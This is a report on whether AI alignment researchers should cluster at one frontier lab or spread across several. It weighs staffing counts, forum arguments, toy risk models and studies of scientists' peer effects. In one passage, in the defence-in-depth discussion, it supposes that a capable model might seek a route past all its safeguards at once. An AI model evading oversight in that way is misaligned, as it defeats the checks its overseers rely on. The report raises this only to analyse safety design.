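# Should alignment researchers concentrate at a few frontier AI labs or spread across many?

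## Where do alignment researchers work now?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are frontier labs, and Meta and several Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, compete at that level or slightly behind it. Engineers at these companies train a very large network on text and then on feedback, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. The resulting model behaves mostly as they hoped, for reasons that nobody fully understands. Alignment research is the technical work of making such systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and of detecting when they do not.

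Only a few hundred people do alignment research full-time, and they disagree about where they should work. Some favour putting most alignment researchers in large teams at one or two labs, while others favour having at least a few at every frontier lab. Anthropic comes up constantly in this debate. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, largely out of concern about safety, and it has since hired many of the field's most experienced people.

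### What safety staff do

"Safety staff" means everyone at a lab whose main job is reducing harm from its models, including alignment researchers.

Alignment researchers work much like other machine learning researchers: they run an experiment on a model, study the results, and run it again. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the patterns inside a network represent, so that they might one day detect a plan that never appears in the model's answers. Scalable oversight researchers study how a human can check work that is too long or too hard to check directly. Others build situations in which a model could cheat and measure how often it does.

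The rest of the safety staff do work that an outsider might not call research. Red-teamers try to get a model to help with things it should refuse. Trust-and-safety staff deal with the users who succeed at this. Policy staff write and apply the lab's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it does when it finds them. These jobs need different skills, and a person who is good at one may be useless at another, which is a problem for any total count of safety staff.

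### Work that travels and work that stays put

For the question of where people should work, job titles are less help than asking who can use the results.

Exportable research consists of findings and tools that other labs can use once they are shared. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. People look at pairs of a model's outputs and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. The main model then trains against the reward model's scores, so that it produces more of what people would have picked. OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT, and the other frontier labs adopted versions of it. A lab that employed none of the inventors could have the idea for the price of reading the paper. (Some critics hold this against it, since a model that does what people want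 is also easier to sell, and the method probably sped up the whole industry.)

Implementation work means applying safety measures to one lab's own models and systems, and it helps only the lab where it is done. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes much of this work. OpenAI contains its models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once its own staff start using them, and adds protections against misuse before the public gets access. Engineers have to fit each measure to OpenAI's own systems, so even perfect implementation there doesn't make xAI's models safer. Someone at xAI could read OpenAI's account and build the equivalent, but xAI would need its own people to do that work.

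The line between local and exportable work is blurry. Other labs can reuse the design of a sandbox, though not the sandbox itself. Learning from human feedback takes a lot of local work, because people at each lab have to collect the comparisons and notice when the model has merely learned to flatter the people making them. Exportable work is work that other labs could use, but the researchers' employer decides whether they get it. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke reports hearing from acquaintances who do safety research at DeepMind that they have a harder time getting resources or permission to publish. This is hearsay, but it illustrates how research that could help everyone might end up helping only one company.

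A lab with no alignment researchers of its own would lose little if nearly all useful safety work were exportable, but a great deal if nearly all of it were implementation work. None of the headcounts below is broken down by these two types of work.

### Who decides where researchers go

The current distribution of alignment researchers across labs resulted from many separate choices by people who were mostly not thinking about the overall distribution.

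Researchers choose among the offers they get by weighing colleagues, pay, access to strong models and how much they trust the people in charge. Trust can shift quickly. In May 2024 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that chief executive Sam Altman had given the board misleading information about safety standards. Lazzaro (2024) reported in Fortune that growing distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. Some people publish their reasons at length. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains the decision to leave a large grantmaker and help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

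Where alignment researchers work depends partly on which jobs labs create. Research is a small share of the openings at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies where most people would expect an alignment researcher to apply. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the labs' open roles in early March 2026. Research of every kind made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related roles made up 31 percent and 28 percent, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. Denain and Hutcheson did not separate safety research from other research. They also warn that postings describe the roles a company wants to fill, which may differ a lot from the staff it has, and that a single listing can lead to ten hires or none, so these figures cannot be used to rank the labs on safety.

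Alignment researchers can spread across many labs only if those labs are willing to hire them, and some may not be. If one lab wants them more than the others do, they can end up concentrated there without anyone planning it.

Funders, training programmes and career advisers influence researchers before they take a job. Funders pay for most of the alternatives to a lab job, such as non-profit research groups and some university teams. Training programmes such as MATS turn graduates and career-changers into plausible candidates. Career advisers give those candidates reasons both for and against joining a frontier lab. The labs have the strongest models, the most computing power and many of the best colleagues, but most jobs there also speed up the development of systems that the adviser may consider dangerous, and the pay makes it hard to leave.

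Many people came into AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Some of its members now complain that its AI safety wing has become a recruitment programme for Anthropic. People who work at Anthropic see it differently. One early employee has written that the company looked like an extraordinarily good way to make AI go well in 2021 and still does, and that they would quit if that changed. A steady flow of people toward one employer is consistent with a biased pipeline, but also with many careful people weighing their options and reaching the same conclusion.

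Researchers, funders and labs therefore have different amounts of influence over how concentrated the field is. A researcher can move only themselves, while a funder who backs a new organisation may move thirty people, and a lab that opens or closes a team may move more.

### How many people, and at which labs

The most detailed count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety work and estimates the full-time-equivalent staff at each. The total is about 600 people worldwide, up from the same author's estimate of 300 for 2022. Another 500 or so work on policy, governance and advocacy.

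On these figures, most of the technical field works outside the frontier labs. Anthropic has 40 technical safety people, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, for a total of 90, or about 15 percent of the field. The largest team on the list, with 50 people, is at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It is an outside evaluator, meaning an organisation that tests labs' models or safety measures but is not a lab itself. Two other evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, have 31 and 19. If the numbers are right, these three evaluators together employ 100 technical safety people, slightly more than the four labs.

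The lab numbers are probably wrong. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made a self-described intuitive guess. This method should work tolerably well for a non-profit with twelve people and a staff page, but it works badly for a company with thousands of employees and no public list of who does what. One reader was surprised by how low the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had already passed 40. The author agreed that both figures might be too low, partly because the labs were growing fast and partly because many of their staff work on safety only some of the time. Other entries also look doubtful. MATS, a training programme, is listed with 20 people and OpenAI with 15. The companion list of non-technical staff gives OpenAI and DeepMind ten each and omits Anthropic, which must be an oversight.

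Ben Plaut, who works on technical safety in academia, made a more basic objection to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He argued that it counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses the many academics who do safety work without the label, as well as many Chinese groups. It also overcounts somewhat, because not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but Plaut expects the undercounting to outweigh this. The author accepted the point about labels in the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

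The 2025 version of the count also raised the estimates for past years. One commenter reasoned that each year's count must therefore miss people who only come to light later, and suggested that the true present figure might be 50 to 100 percent higher. The 2025 version does add organisations that the earlier list missed, which supports this argument. But part of the increase comes from a change in method. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while the 2025 version assumes that each has always had its present size, which raises the past estimates even if nobody has discovered anyone new. Something between 600 and 1,000 technical people seems a fair guess for late 2025, with most of the uncertainty about the labs and China.

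In March 2026, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published what she calls a rough estimate of safety staffing at AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, she estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent. The summary lists roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those two numbers belong to the same tally, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them.

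| Lab | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*: technical safety staff | Olson, as Mentat reports her count: all safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 |
| Anthropic | 40 | about 170 with Google DeepMind (by subtraction) |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | about 170 with Anthropic (by subtraction) |
| xAI | not listed | 2 or 3 |
| Meta | 5 | not counted |

OpenAI has the fewest people of the three big labs in one column and probably the most in the other. It surely did not hire 185 alignment researchers over one winter, so the two columns probably count different roles. Mentat notes that Olson's method is not public and that nobody has said what counts as a safety role, which could include alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy. OpenAI runs the most widely used chatbot in the world, so it presumably needs many people to deal with misuse. Including them in the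 count will put OpenAI at the top, but a count based on authorship of alignment papers will miss almost all of them.

OpenAI probably has the largest safety staff and Anthropic the most alignment researchers. The claim about Anthropic is better supported. In a forum discussion of where the field's talent had gone, one participant listed from memory thirty people at Anthropic who had worked on safety for years before joining, twenty-one of them at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The participant expected to be wrong about two or so, and thought there might be another thirty who were less clear-cut. If one person can recall thirty veterans, a total of 40 for the whole company is hard to believe.

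### Does Anthropic have more than half the field?

A much bolder figure also circulates. In an argument about how closely effective altruism and Anthropic overlap, one forum commenter wrote that more than half of the "talent-weighted" safety people in effective altruism work at Anthropic. Another participant was sceptical, especially if the claim was meant to cover non-technical people. The commenter replied that the figure came from spreadsheets made over several years and checked informally with others, and that the current guess was around 55 percent. (A straightforward list of organisations with full-time safety staff gave an even higher share, which the commenter thought was an overcount.)

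The 55 percent figure is far from the other numbers. Anthropic's 40 people are under 7 percent of the 600 in the field growth analysis. If Anthropic's figure were tripled and everyone else's stayed the same, its share would still be only about 18 percent. To hold 55 percent of that field by headcount, Anthropic would need nearly 700 technical safety researchers, almost twice as many as Olson found at four labs combined.

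The 55 percent estimate covers only people in effective altruism, which leaves out many academics, most government staff and nearly everyone in China. It also weights people by talent, so somebody had to decide how many ordinary researchers a very good one counts as. If a handful of people produce most of the important results, a weighted figure would be closer to what matters than a headcount. But the weights are one person's judgement, and nobody else can check them. The estimate is some evidence that Anthropic employs an unusual share of experienced people from one community, but it doesn't show that Anthropic employs most alignment researchers.

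For choosing between concentration and dispersal, Anthropic's share of lab researchers may be the more useful number. In the field growth analysis, Anthropic has 40 of the 90 researchers at the four labs, or 44 percent. Both counts are shaky, but the share would stay about the same if they were off by a similar proportion at each lab. This suggests that the labs' alignment researchers are already somewhat concentrated at one employer, while the field as a whole is not.

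### Counting papers instead of people

Finke avoided the problem of job titles by counting the labs' publications. Finke's acquaintances more or less take for granted a ranking of labs by their commitment to making AI go well: Anthropic first, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied for second, Meta and xAI further down, and the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu at the bottom. Finke wanted to see whether publications supported this ranking for the top three.

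Finke used a program to collect 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Finke then used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate, from each title, the probability that the piece was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded each safety probability to a yes or no, then fitted a curve to the results to estimate the share of each company's publications that were about safety over time.

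OpenAI's share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was falling. Finke called Anthropic's falling share the biggest surprise in the data, and concluded that the company's reputation for safety rests mostly on what it did around 2023 and that someone judging by recent output alone might put it level with OpenAI.

Readers raised two objections that seriously weaken this. The first was that the program read Anthropic's main research page but missed its separate alignment blog, the only place where much of its safety work appears. If Anthropic's researchers used that blog more over the years, the safety share on the main page would fall even if they were writing more about safety. Finke accepted the correction and promised a second version. The other objection applies to every lab. Companies rarely publish work that improves their main models, because competitors would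 use it, but they are often willing to publish safety work and, at DeepMind, research in the natural sciences. The safety share of published work therefore depends heavily on what each company withholds. Finke replied that successful results should become public after about six months. The commenter thought that most do not, and that no public data could answer the question.

The sample is also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, and Finke reports that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. Finke described the exercise, fairly, as an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to the thing of interest. The falling line for Anthropic may reflect more product announcements, so it shouldn't be read as a fall in the number of alignment researchers there.

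Publications have one advantage over headcounts, which is that they capture only work shared outside the lab. A lab with 200 safety staff and few papers might be helping its own users a great deal but other labs' users hardly at all.

### What the counts leave out

None of these tallies includes a Chinese lab. The field growth analysis lists one technical group from China, a team of ten at Peking University. The only figure here for Meta is five people. The Chinese labs' low reputation among Finke's acquaintances may be deserved, but no headcount supports it. This is a serious gap in the case for dispersal, which depends on how many people already work at the labs that seem to have the fewest.

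The figures also go out of date quickly. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president, and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. After such a merger, a person may drop out of the next count while doing the same work, or stay in it while doing something else. In August a dispute arose over whether OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, still existed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says that the team remains.

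## What would have to be true for concentration to beat dispersal?

In late 2024 Mark Xu, a researcher at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, argued in a short post that too many safety researchers might be going to Anthropic and too few to Google DeepMind. His list of considerations and the replies to it covered most of the factors that the choice between concentration and dispersal depends on, but nobody in the thread tried to quantify them.

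### Xu's case for DeepMind

Xu first considered which lab will build the most capable models. DeepMind plausibly will, because it has a lot of talent and computers. If so, the quality of DeepMind's own safety team matters a great deal, and an excellent team at Anthropic would not be working directly on the system that most needs attention.

Anthropic rented its computers. Xu worried that Amazon, or whoever else Anthropic was renting from, might start a competing lab and stop renting out most of those computers.

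Xu thought that people choose Anthropic anyway partly because it had the stronger safety culture, which makes it a more pleasant place for the average safety researcher to work. That is a good reason to take a job, but it could draw people away from the lab where they would reduce risk the most. Some people had perhaps also picked Anthropic to avoid moving, since DeepMind had only recently opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area. Xu had also heard that many researchers join Anthropic without considering DeepMind, but had no first-hand evidence of this.

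The argument from pleasantness is weaker than it looks. A safety researcher may enjoy working at Anthropic because managers there read the research and supply the computing power, and those things also make the research better. Xu conceded part of this: safety work at DeepMind involves more politics and bureaucracy, so a researcher might get less done there. But Xu thought this counts most if a researcher's impact comes mainly from the research itself, which Xu found possible but "not that plausible". So Xu's case leans on the idea that safety researchers do much of their good by other means, such as influencing the company around them. (Xu also thought that choosing between these two labs probably matters less than choosing between a lab and an organisation outside the labs.)

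### Rented computers, two years on

Some companies that rent computing power to Anthropic also own competing labs. Google owns DeepMind, and SpaceX owns xAI. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic's scramble for cloud deals with these two companies and others after unexpectedly high demand for its products.

Anthropic has also been adding suppliers. In July it agreed to buy chips from AMD, which runs no frontier lab (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). In August it signed a $10 billion agreement with a seven-month-old startup, which Hsiao (*Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, 2026) took as a sign that Anthropic now buys computing power the way an investor hedges. The investors Macquarie and GIC will own and fund new American data centres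 that Anthropic will rent (Dina, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, 2026). The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports early talks to lease up to a gigawatt directly from a developer, as part of a major effort to rely less on cloud providers. By October, when Anthropic filed to go public, it was planning its own data centres and up to $567 billion of spending on computing (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

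Losing one compute provider would therefore hurt Anthropic less than it would have in 2024. A fall in revenue might hurt more, since Anthropic has to pay its providers. These risks affect where researchers should work only because they affect Anthropic's chances of staying at the frontier. If Anthropic fell behind, other labs could still use its exportable research, but its implementation work would protect a model that mattered less.

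### The replies about productivity

One commenter answered that concentrating strong researchers might be good if the returns compound. They give each other feedback, and newcomers learn from them. A colleague who has already tried an idea can save someone three months on it. If each good colleague makes the others better, a team of forty produces more than four separate teams of ten. In an earlier forum discussion about merging AI safety organisations, one participant put this more bluntly, saying they thought ten top researchers in one organisation would be far more productive than five organisations with two each. Another replied that communication overhead grows quickly with size, which is why people advise startups to outsource whatever isn't central. Both effects are surely real, and the disagreement is over which is larger in labs of the size that exist now.

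The commenter who raised compounding returns also guessed that Anthropic gives its safety teams substantially more computing power per researcher than DeepMind does. That would weaken Xu's point about DeepMind's computers, because a company's chips help its safety team only if the team gets to use them. The evidence is thin on both sides. DeepMind's safety team says in its recruitment post, *AGI safety and alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, that its computing power is substantial, that people are its biggest bottleneck, and that it expects new hires to make a significant difference. A team that is trying to hire has good reason to write this, though it may also be true. On the other side, *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* reports hearsay that safety researchers at DeepMind have a harder time getting resources.

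The deeper disagreement is about what the extra productivity would be used for. This commenter thought that research output probably dominates the other considerations, which is close to the opposite of Xu's view. Someone else in the thread argued that alignment research has value wherever people do it, and that if they publish it, nobody should hold its origin against it too much. That seems right for research that other labs can use, but it counts against Xu's view. Researchers doing that kind of work should go wherever they produce the most, and if strong colleagues help, that will be wherever the strong colleagues already are. Implementation work is different, because a researcher who is twice as productive at Anthropic still does nothing for DeepMind's models.

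Two members of DeepMind's safety team also replied. Both liked the post and invited readers to join them, and one added that it seemed important for every lab to have a good safety team.

### O-rings and Swiss cheese

The LessWrong user kave told Xu that the answer depends on whether the O-ring model or the Swiss cheese model better fits a lab's safety work.

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory describes production in which one badly done task ruins the value of the rest. It is named after the rubber seal that failed in a booster rocket of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, causing the shuttle to break apart even though nearly everything else on board was working. In Kremer's theory, good workers are worth the most alongside other good workers, so they end up in the same firms.

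The Swiss cheese model comes from the psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial and aviation accidents. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it. If a failure gets through one slice, the next will probably stop it, so an accident happens only when the holes line up.

An example with invented numbers shows why the O-ring case matters for where people work. Suppose a lab needs all five of its safeguards to hold, and a new researcher can raise one safeguard's chance of holding from 50 percent to 90 percent. At a careful lab, where the other four each have a 90 percent chance of holding, the researcher raises the chance that all five hold by 0.4 × 0.9⁴, or 26 percentage points. At a careless lab, where the other four are each at 50 percent, the increase is 0.4 × 0.5⁴, or 2.5 points, so the same person does about ten times as much good at the careful lab.

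Suppose instead that each safeguard stops half of the failures that reach it, and that any one of them is enough to stop a failure. At a lab with no safeguards, the first one stops 50 percent of failures. At a lab that already has four, one in sixteen failures gets through, and one more safeguard stops half of those, or about 3 percent of all failures. This time the researcher should go to the lab with the fewest safeguards.

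Kave added that people who lean towards the O-ring view might be less excited about working at a frontier lab in general. That follows, because one safety researcher can't fix every weak part of a company.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single idea will solve AI safety, and that labs will need defence in depth, with a lot of work on safety infrastructure both before and after they release a model. Much of that is implementation work, so if the argument is right, each lab needs its own people to do it. But layers of defence multiply protection only when they fail for different reasons. A capable model trying to get past its safeguards would look for a route through all of them at once, and the layers might then fail together.

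Real labs probably have both layers and O-rings. Five independent methods of detecting a deceptive model are layers, and adding a sixth helps a little. The person who decides on a release is an O-ring, because the lab gets no benefit from any of these methods if that person ignores them all.

### A small calculation

The following calculation is original to this report and uses invented numbers. It is meant only to show which assumptions the answer depends on.

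Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and four labs. One lab will build a dangerous system, and each is equally likely to do so. Let f(n) be the share of a lab's risk that n researchers there remove. The expected share of risk removed is the average of f(n) over the four labs.

With diminishing returns, each added researcher achieves less than the one before. A simple formula with this property is f(n) = n/(n + 20), where f(n) is the share of a lab's risk that n researchers remove. Under this formula, the first 20 researchers remove half the risk, and the next 20 bring the total only to two thirds.

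- Dispersal puts 25 people at each lab. Each team removes 25/45 = 0.56 of the risk, so the average is also 0.56.
- Concentration puts all 100 at one lab. They remove 100/120 = 0.83 of the risk there and nothing at the other three, so the average is 0.83/4 = 0.21.

Making the big team more productive cannot make concentration beat dispersal here. Even a perfect team at one lab removes only 0.25 of the total risk, because the danger comes from somewhere else three times out of four.

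With critical mass, a team achieves little until it reaches a certain size, after which results rise quickly. The formula f(n) = n⁴/(n⁴ + 60⁴) has this shape and is steep around 60 people. For small teams it is roughly (n/60)⁴, as though the work consisted of four essential jobs and a small team did each one badly. It is therefore a fair model of the O-ring view, while diminishing returns fit the Swiss cheese view better.

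- Dispersal: 25⁴ is 390,625 and 60⁴ is 12,960,000, so each team removes 390,625/13,350,625 = 0.03 of the risk.
- Concentration: 100⁴ is 100,000,000, so the team removes 100,000,000/112,960,000 = 0.89 of the risk at its own lab, and the average is 0.89/4 = 0.22.

Concentration now removes about seven times as much risk as dispersal, although it still leaves more than three quarters of the risk. The result also depends on the field being small. With 180 researchers, one team would remove 25% of the risk, two teams of 90 would remove 42%, and four teams of 45 would remove 24%. Someone who believes in critical mass should therefore want to fill one lab before starting on the next, and the field may already be large enough for a second.

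The calculations so far leave out spillover between labs. Suppose that half of each lab's safety work also benefits the others. Under dispersal, each lab then has its own 25 researchers plus half the benefit of the other 75, or effectively 62.5. Under concentration, the big lab has 100 and each of the others effectively has 50. On the critical-mass curve, f(62.5) is 0.54, so dispersal removes 0.54 of the risk, while concentration removes (0.89 + 3 × 0.33)/4 = 0.47.

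Dispersal now does better than concentration on the curve that had favoured concentration, because borrowed work lifts all four small teams past the critical size. Dispersal overtakes concentration when spillover reaches about 28 percent.

Finally, if working together makes researchers 10 percent more productive, the big lab has the equivalent of 110 researchers and the others have the equivalent of 55 each. Concentration then removes (0.92 + 3 × 0.41)/4 = 0.54, which ties with dispersal.

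| Assumptions | 25 at each lab | 100 at one lab |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, no spillover | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Critical mass, no spillover | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Diminishing returns, half spills over | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Critical mass, half spills over | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Diminishing returns, half spills over, 10% gain from working together | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Critical mass, half spills over, 10% gain from working together | 0.54 | 0.54 |

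If half the work done at one lab also helps the others, the choice matters much less on either curve, and even a modest gain from working together makes concentration the better option. The choice matters a great deal if none of the work helps other labs, and which option is better then depends on the shape of the curve.

The spillover rows probably overstate the case for concentration. In those rows, each of the three empty labs has the equivalent of 50 researchers, even though it has no alignment researchers to use the findings. If those labs absorbed only a quarter of the big team's work, each would have the equivalent of 25 researchers, and the result for concentration on the critical-mass curve would fall from 0.47 to 0.24.

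### When one lab is likelier to lead

Some labs are more likely than others to build the dangerous system, which is the point underlying Xu's argument about DeepMind's computers. Spreading researchers evenly removes the same share of risk whichever lab builds it. Concentration becomes more valuable as the chance increases that the big team is at that lab.

With diminishing returns and no spillover, concentration wins only if the chosen lab has at least a two-thirds chance of building the system, since 0.67 × 0.83 = 0.56. With critical mass, the threshold is 38 percent if there is half spillover and about 3 percent if there is none. Somebody who believes in critical mass and is confident about which lab will lead therefore has a strong case for putting everyone there. If that lab is DeepMind, this is a case for concentrating at DeepMind, whereas people usually cite Xu in favour of spreading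 out.

The best allocation is often lopsided. Consider a case where one lab has a 70 percent chance of leading and three others have 10 percent each, with diminishing returns to adding researchers at a lab and no spillover between labs. If all 100 researchers go to the likely leader, they remove 58 percent of the risk, and if they spread out evenly, they remove 56 percent. Sending 64 to the likely leader and 12 to each of the others removes 65 percent.

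### Where the next researcher should go

Researchers choose jobs individually, and nobody places 100 of them at once. A researcher with two job offers needs to compare the marginal value of each, meaning the good done by adding one more person to that team, and the rule is to go where it is highest. If everyone followed this rule, people would move until one more researcher did equal good at every lab that still had alignment researchers. Xu stated the same rule for research topics in a related post, arguing that people should shift between two areas until one more unit of work in either lowers the chance of catastrophe by the same amount.

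The field growth analysis, which is shaky, puts 40 technical safety people at Anthropic and 30 at DeepMind. On the diminishing-returns curve, the 41st person at Anthropic would remove 0.55 percent of the risk there, and the 31st at DeepMind would remove 0.78 percent. If the two labs are equally likely to build the dangerous system, a new person does about 1.4 times as much good at DeepMind. Better colleagues and more computing power at Anthropic would have to make that person at least 1.4 times as productive to cancel the difference. On the critical-mass curve, the figures are 1.4 percent at Anthropic and 0.77 percent at DeepMind, so the same person would do more good at Anthropic.

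A critic of Xu's post about research topics rejected the premise of this reasoning, arguing that every project has bottlenecks and extra work that doesn't address one is approximately useless, however easy it is to make progress on. Xu replied that effort should go where it changes the total fastest, which need not be where the largest problem is. Xu also doubted that anyone can reliably find the bottlenecks in advance by thinking about them. The critic's view resembles the flat beginning of the critical-mass curve, where a few extra people achieve almost nothing, though neither the critic nor Xu was discussing labs.

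On that flat part, the rule can also keep everyone at one lab when moving a group would do more good. If 200 researchers work at one lab and none at the other three, with critical mass and no spillover, they remove nearly all the risk at their own lab, or 0.25 of the total. Any one of them who moves to an empty lab does slightly less good than before, so under the rule each should stay. But if 100 of them moved together, the share of total risk removed would rise to 0.44. A researcher deciding alone can follow the rule and never discover this. A funder or lab that can move people in groups should therefore compare what whole groups would achieve, such as a new team of thirty or a hundred.

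### What the evidence has to supply

The calculation turns a vague disagreement into a handful of quantities that somebody could at least try to estimate:

- How the risk removed at a lab changes with the size of its team. The low end matters most, because the case for dispersal fails if five or ten people at a neglected lab achieve nothing.
- How much more productive researchers are in a large group of strong colleagues, after subtracting the cost of coordinating them. If half their work spills over, a gain of about 10 percent is enough to make concentration competitive.
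- How much of one lab's safety work other labs actually take up, including labs with hardly anyone to do the taking up.
- How likely each lab is to build the dangerous system, and how dangerous it would be without any researchers there. Xu's attention was on the smartest models, but a careless lab might do more harm with a slightly weaker one.
- Whether safety staff change what a lab's leaders decide. The formula for f has to stand for this as well as for technical results, and the two may behave quite differently as a team grows. One of the people replying to Xu hoped that Anthropic could still cross a threshold of good enough safety culture and saw no such hope for DeepMind, which would be a kind of critical mass that no count of research output could detect.

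## Are safety researchers more productive in one large team?

If half of each lab's safety work also helps the other labs, one big team needs to make its members only about 10 percent more productive to match four small ones. Nobody has measured that gain for alignment researchers. Economists have measured similar effects for inventors, physicists, chemists and medical scientists, and their estimates range from zero to about 16 percent.

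### Inventors and their cities

The most encouraging evidence for concentration comes from patents. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), the economist Enrico Moretti followed about 110,000 American inventors and compared their output before and after they moved to a city with more inventors in their field. Doubling the size of the local cluster raised an inventor's output by about 5 percent.

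Inventors might move just as their careers are taking off, so Moretti also studied a cluster that shrank for reasons unrelated to its inventors' careers. Rochester, New York, lost about half of its cluster when digital cameras ruined Kodak, its main employer. Rochester inventors outside Kodak and photography then produced about a fifth fewer patents than inventors elsewhere. This is several times the drop that the 5 percent figure implies, perhaps because Kodak's decline also hurt the city in other ways.

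By Moretti's main estimate, going from 25 colleagues to 100, which is two doublings, would raise a researcher's productivity by about 10 percent. That happens to be the gain at which concentration and dispersal tied. But Moretti's clusters are cities, and OpenAI, Anthropic and part of DeepMind's safety team are all in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a researcher who moves between them stays in the same cluster. Moretti's result is a better argument for working in the Bay Area than for joining a particular company, unless most of the benefit comes from discussing unpublished work with colleagues.

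### Losing a colleague

In April 1933 the new Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" staff from German universities. By the end of 1934 it had removed 13.6 percent of physicists, 13.1 percent of chemists and 18.3 percent of mathematicians, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) used this difference to estimate how much good colleagues affect a researcher's productivity. It drew on publication records for everyone who taught these subjects at Germany's 33 universities between 1925 and 1938.

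Scientists who stayed in the affected departments saw no greater fall in output than scientists elsewhere. Waldinger still found no effect when he counted only colleagues in the same specialty as peers, such as the other theoretical physicists in a theoretical physicist's department. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (2012), found that even very high-quality scientists made no difference to the output of the people around them.

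Losing a co-author cut a scientist's output by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry, if the two had written something together in the previous four years. Many of these pairs worked at different universities and collaborated by letter.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, found something similar in modern medicine. They identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and compared their co-authors at American medical schools with matched co-authors of stars who lived. After a star died, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed down. About one in eight had worked at the same institution as the star, and their output fell no more than the rest's. Output fell by about 12 percent for the quarter whose research topics were closest to the star's. It did not fall for people whose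 names always came in the middle of the author list, which in medicine usually means a minor role.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result about location, because a university that loses a star may compensate the people nearby. Still, both studies suggest that scientists gain from the people they work with and very little from sharing a building. This conflicts with Moretti's result, perhaps because professors in the same department can go years without working together. Members of a safety team at a lab share code and write papers together, so they are probably more like co-authors than like members of a 1930s chemistry department.

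If so, the co-author figures are the ones that apply here, but they measure the loss of a single collaborator. They don't show that a 100th colleague adds anything for a researcher who already has five good ones. Some researchers also collaborate across employers, as Waldinger's physicists did by post. This is harder between competing labs, since neither wants the other to see its unreleased models, so spreading researchers across such labs would make them less productive.

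Strong colleagues matter more to newcomers. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of the local faculty was very important for PhD students but had no effect on professors. In the American study, the loss from a star's death was smaller for co-authors who were further into their careers, and it disappeared after 25 years. Almost everybody in alignment is a newcomer by those standards. In a study discussed below, 28 "experienced" researchers averaged two and a half years in AI safety. A large team of strong people may therefore help alignment researchers more than it helped German professors, at least in the researchers' first few years. After that, they could take what they had learned to another lab.

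### How large is large enough?

Critical mass would be the best argument for a very large team. Kenna and Berche (2010) estimated it for British universities in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, using official research ratings from 2008 to compare each group's quality per head with its size. In applied mathematics, where groups ranged from one person to 80, quality rose with size up to about 12 or 13 people and then levelled off.

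Their explanation is that when two members of a group talk, both do slightly better work. A group of 6 people contains 15 pairs, and a group of 12 contains 66. While a group is small enough for everyone to talk to everyone, a newcomer adds their own work and also improves everybody else's. Past the breakpoint, the group splits into subgroups, and a newcomer adds roughly only their own work.

Kenna and Berche then ask where one extra person would do the most good. The value of a newcomer grows in proportion to the group's size up to the breakpoint and is constant above it. A newcomer adds as much to a group at half the breakpoint as to one above the breakpoint, and Kenna and Berche call that half-breakpoint size the critical mass. It is about 6 people in applied mathematics and 13 in physics. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), which applies the same model, gives 2 or fewer for pure mathematics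 and about 20 for medical sciences. A funder with one post to award would therefore do the most good by giving it to a group between critical mass and the breakpoint.

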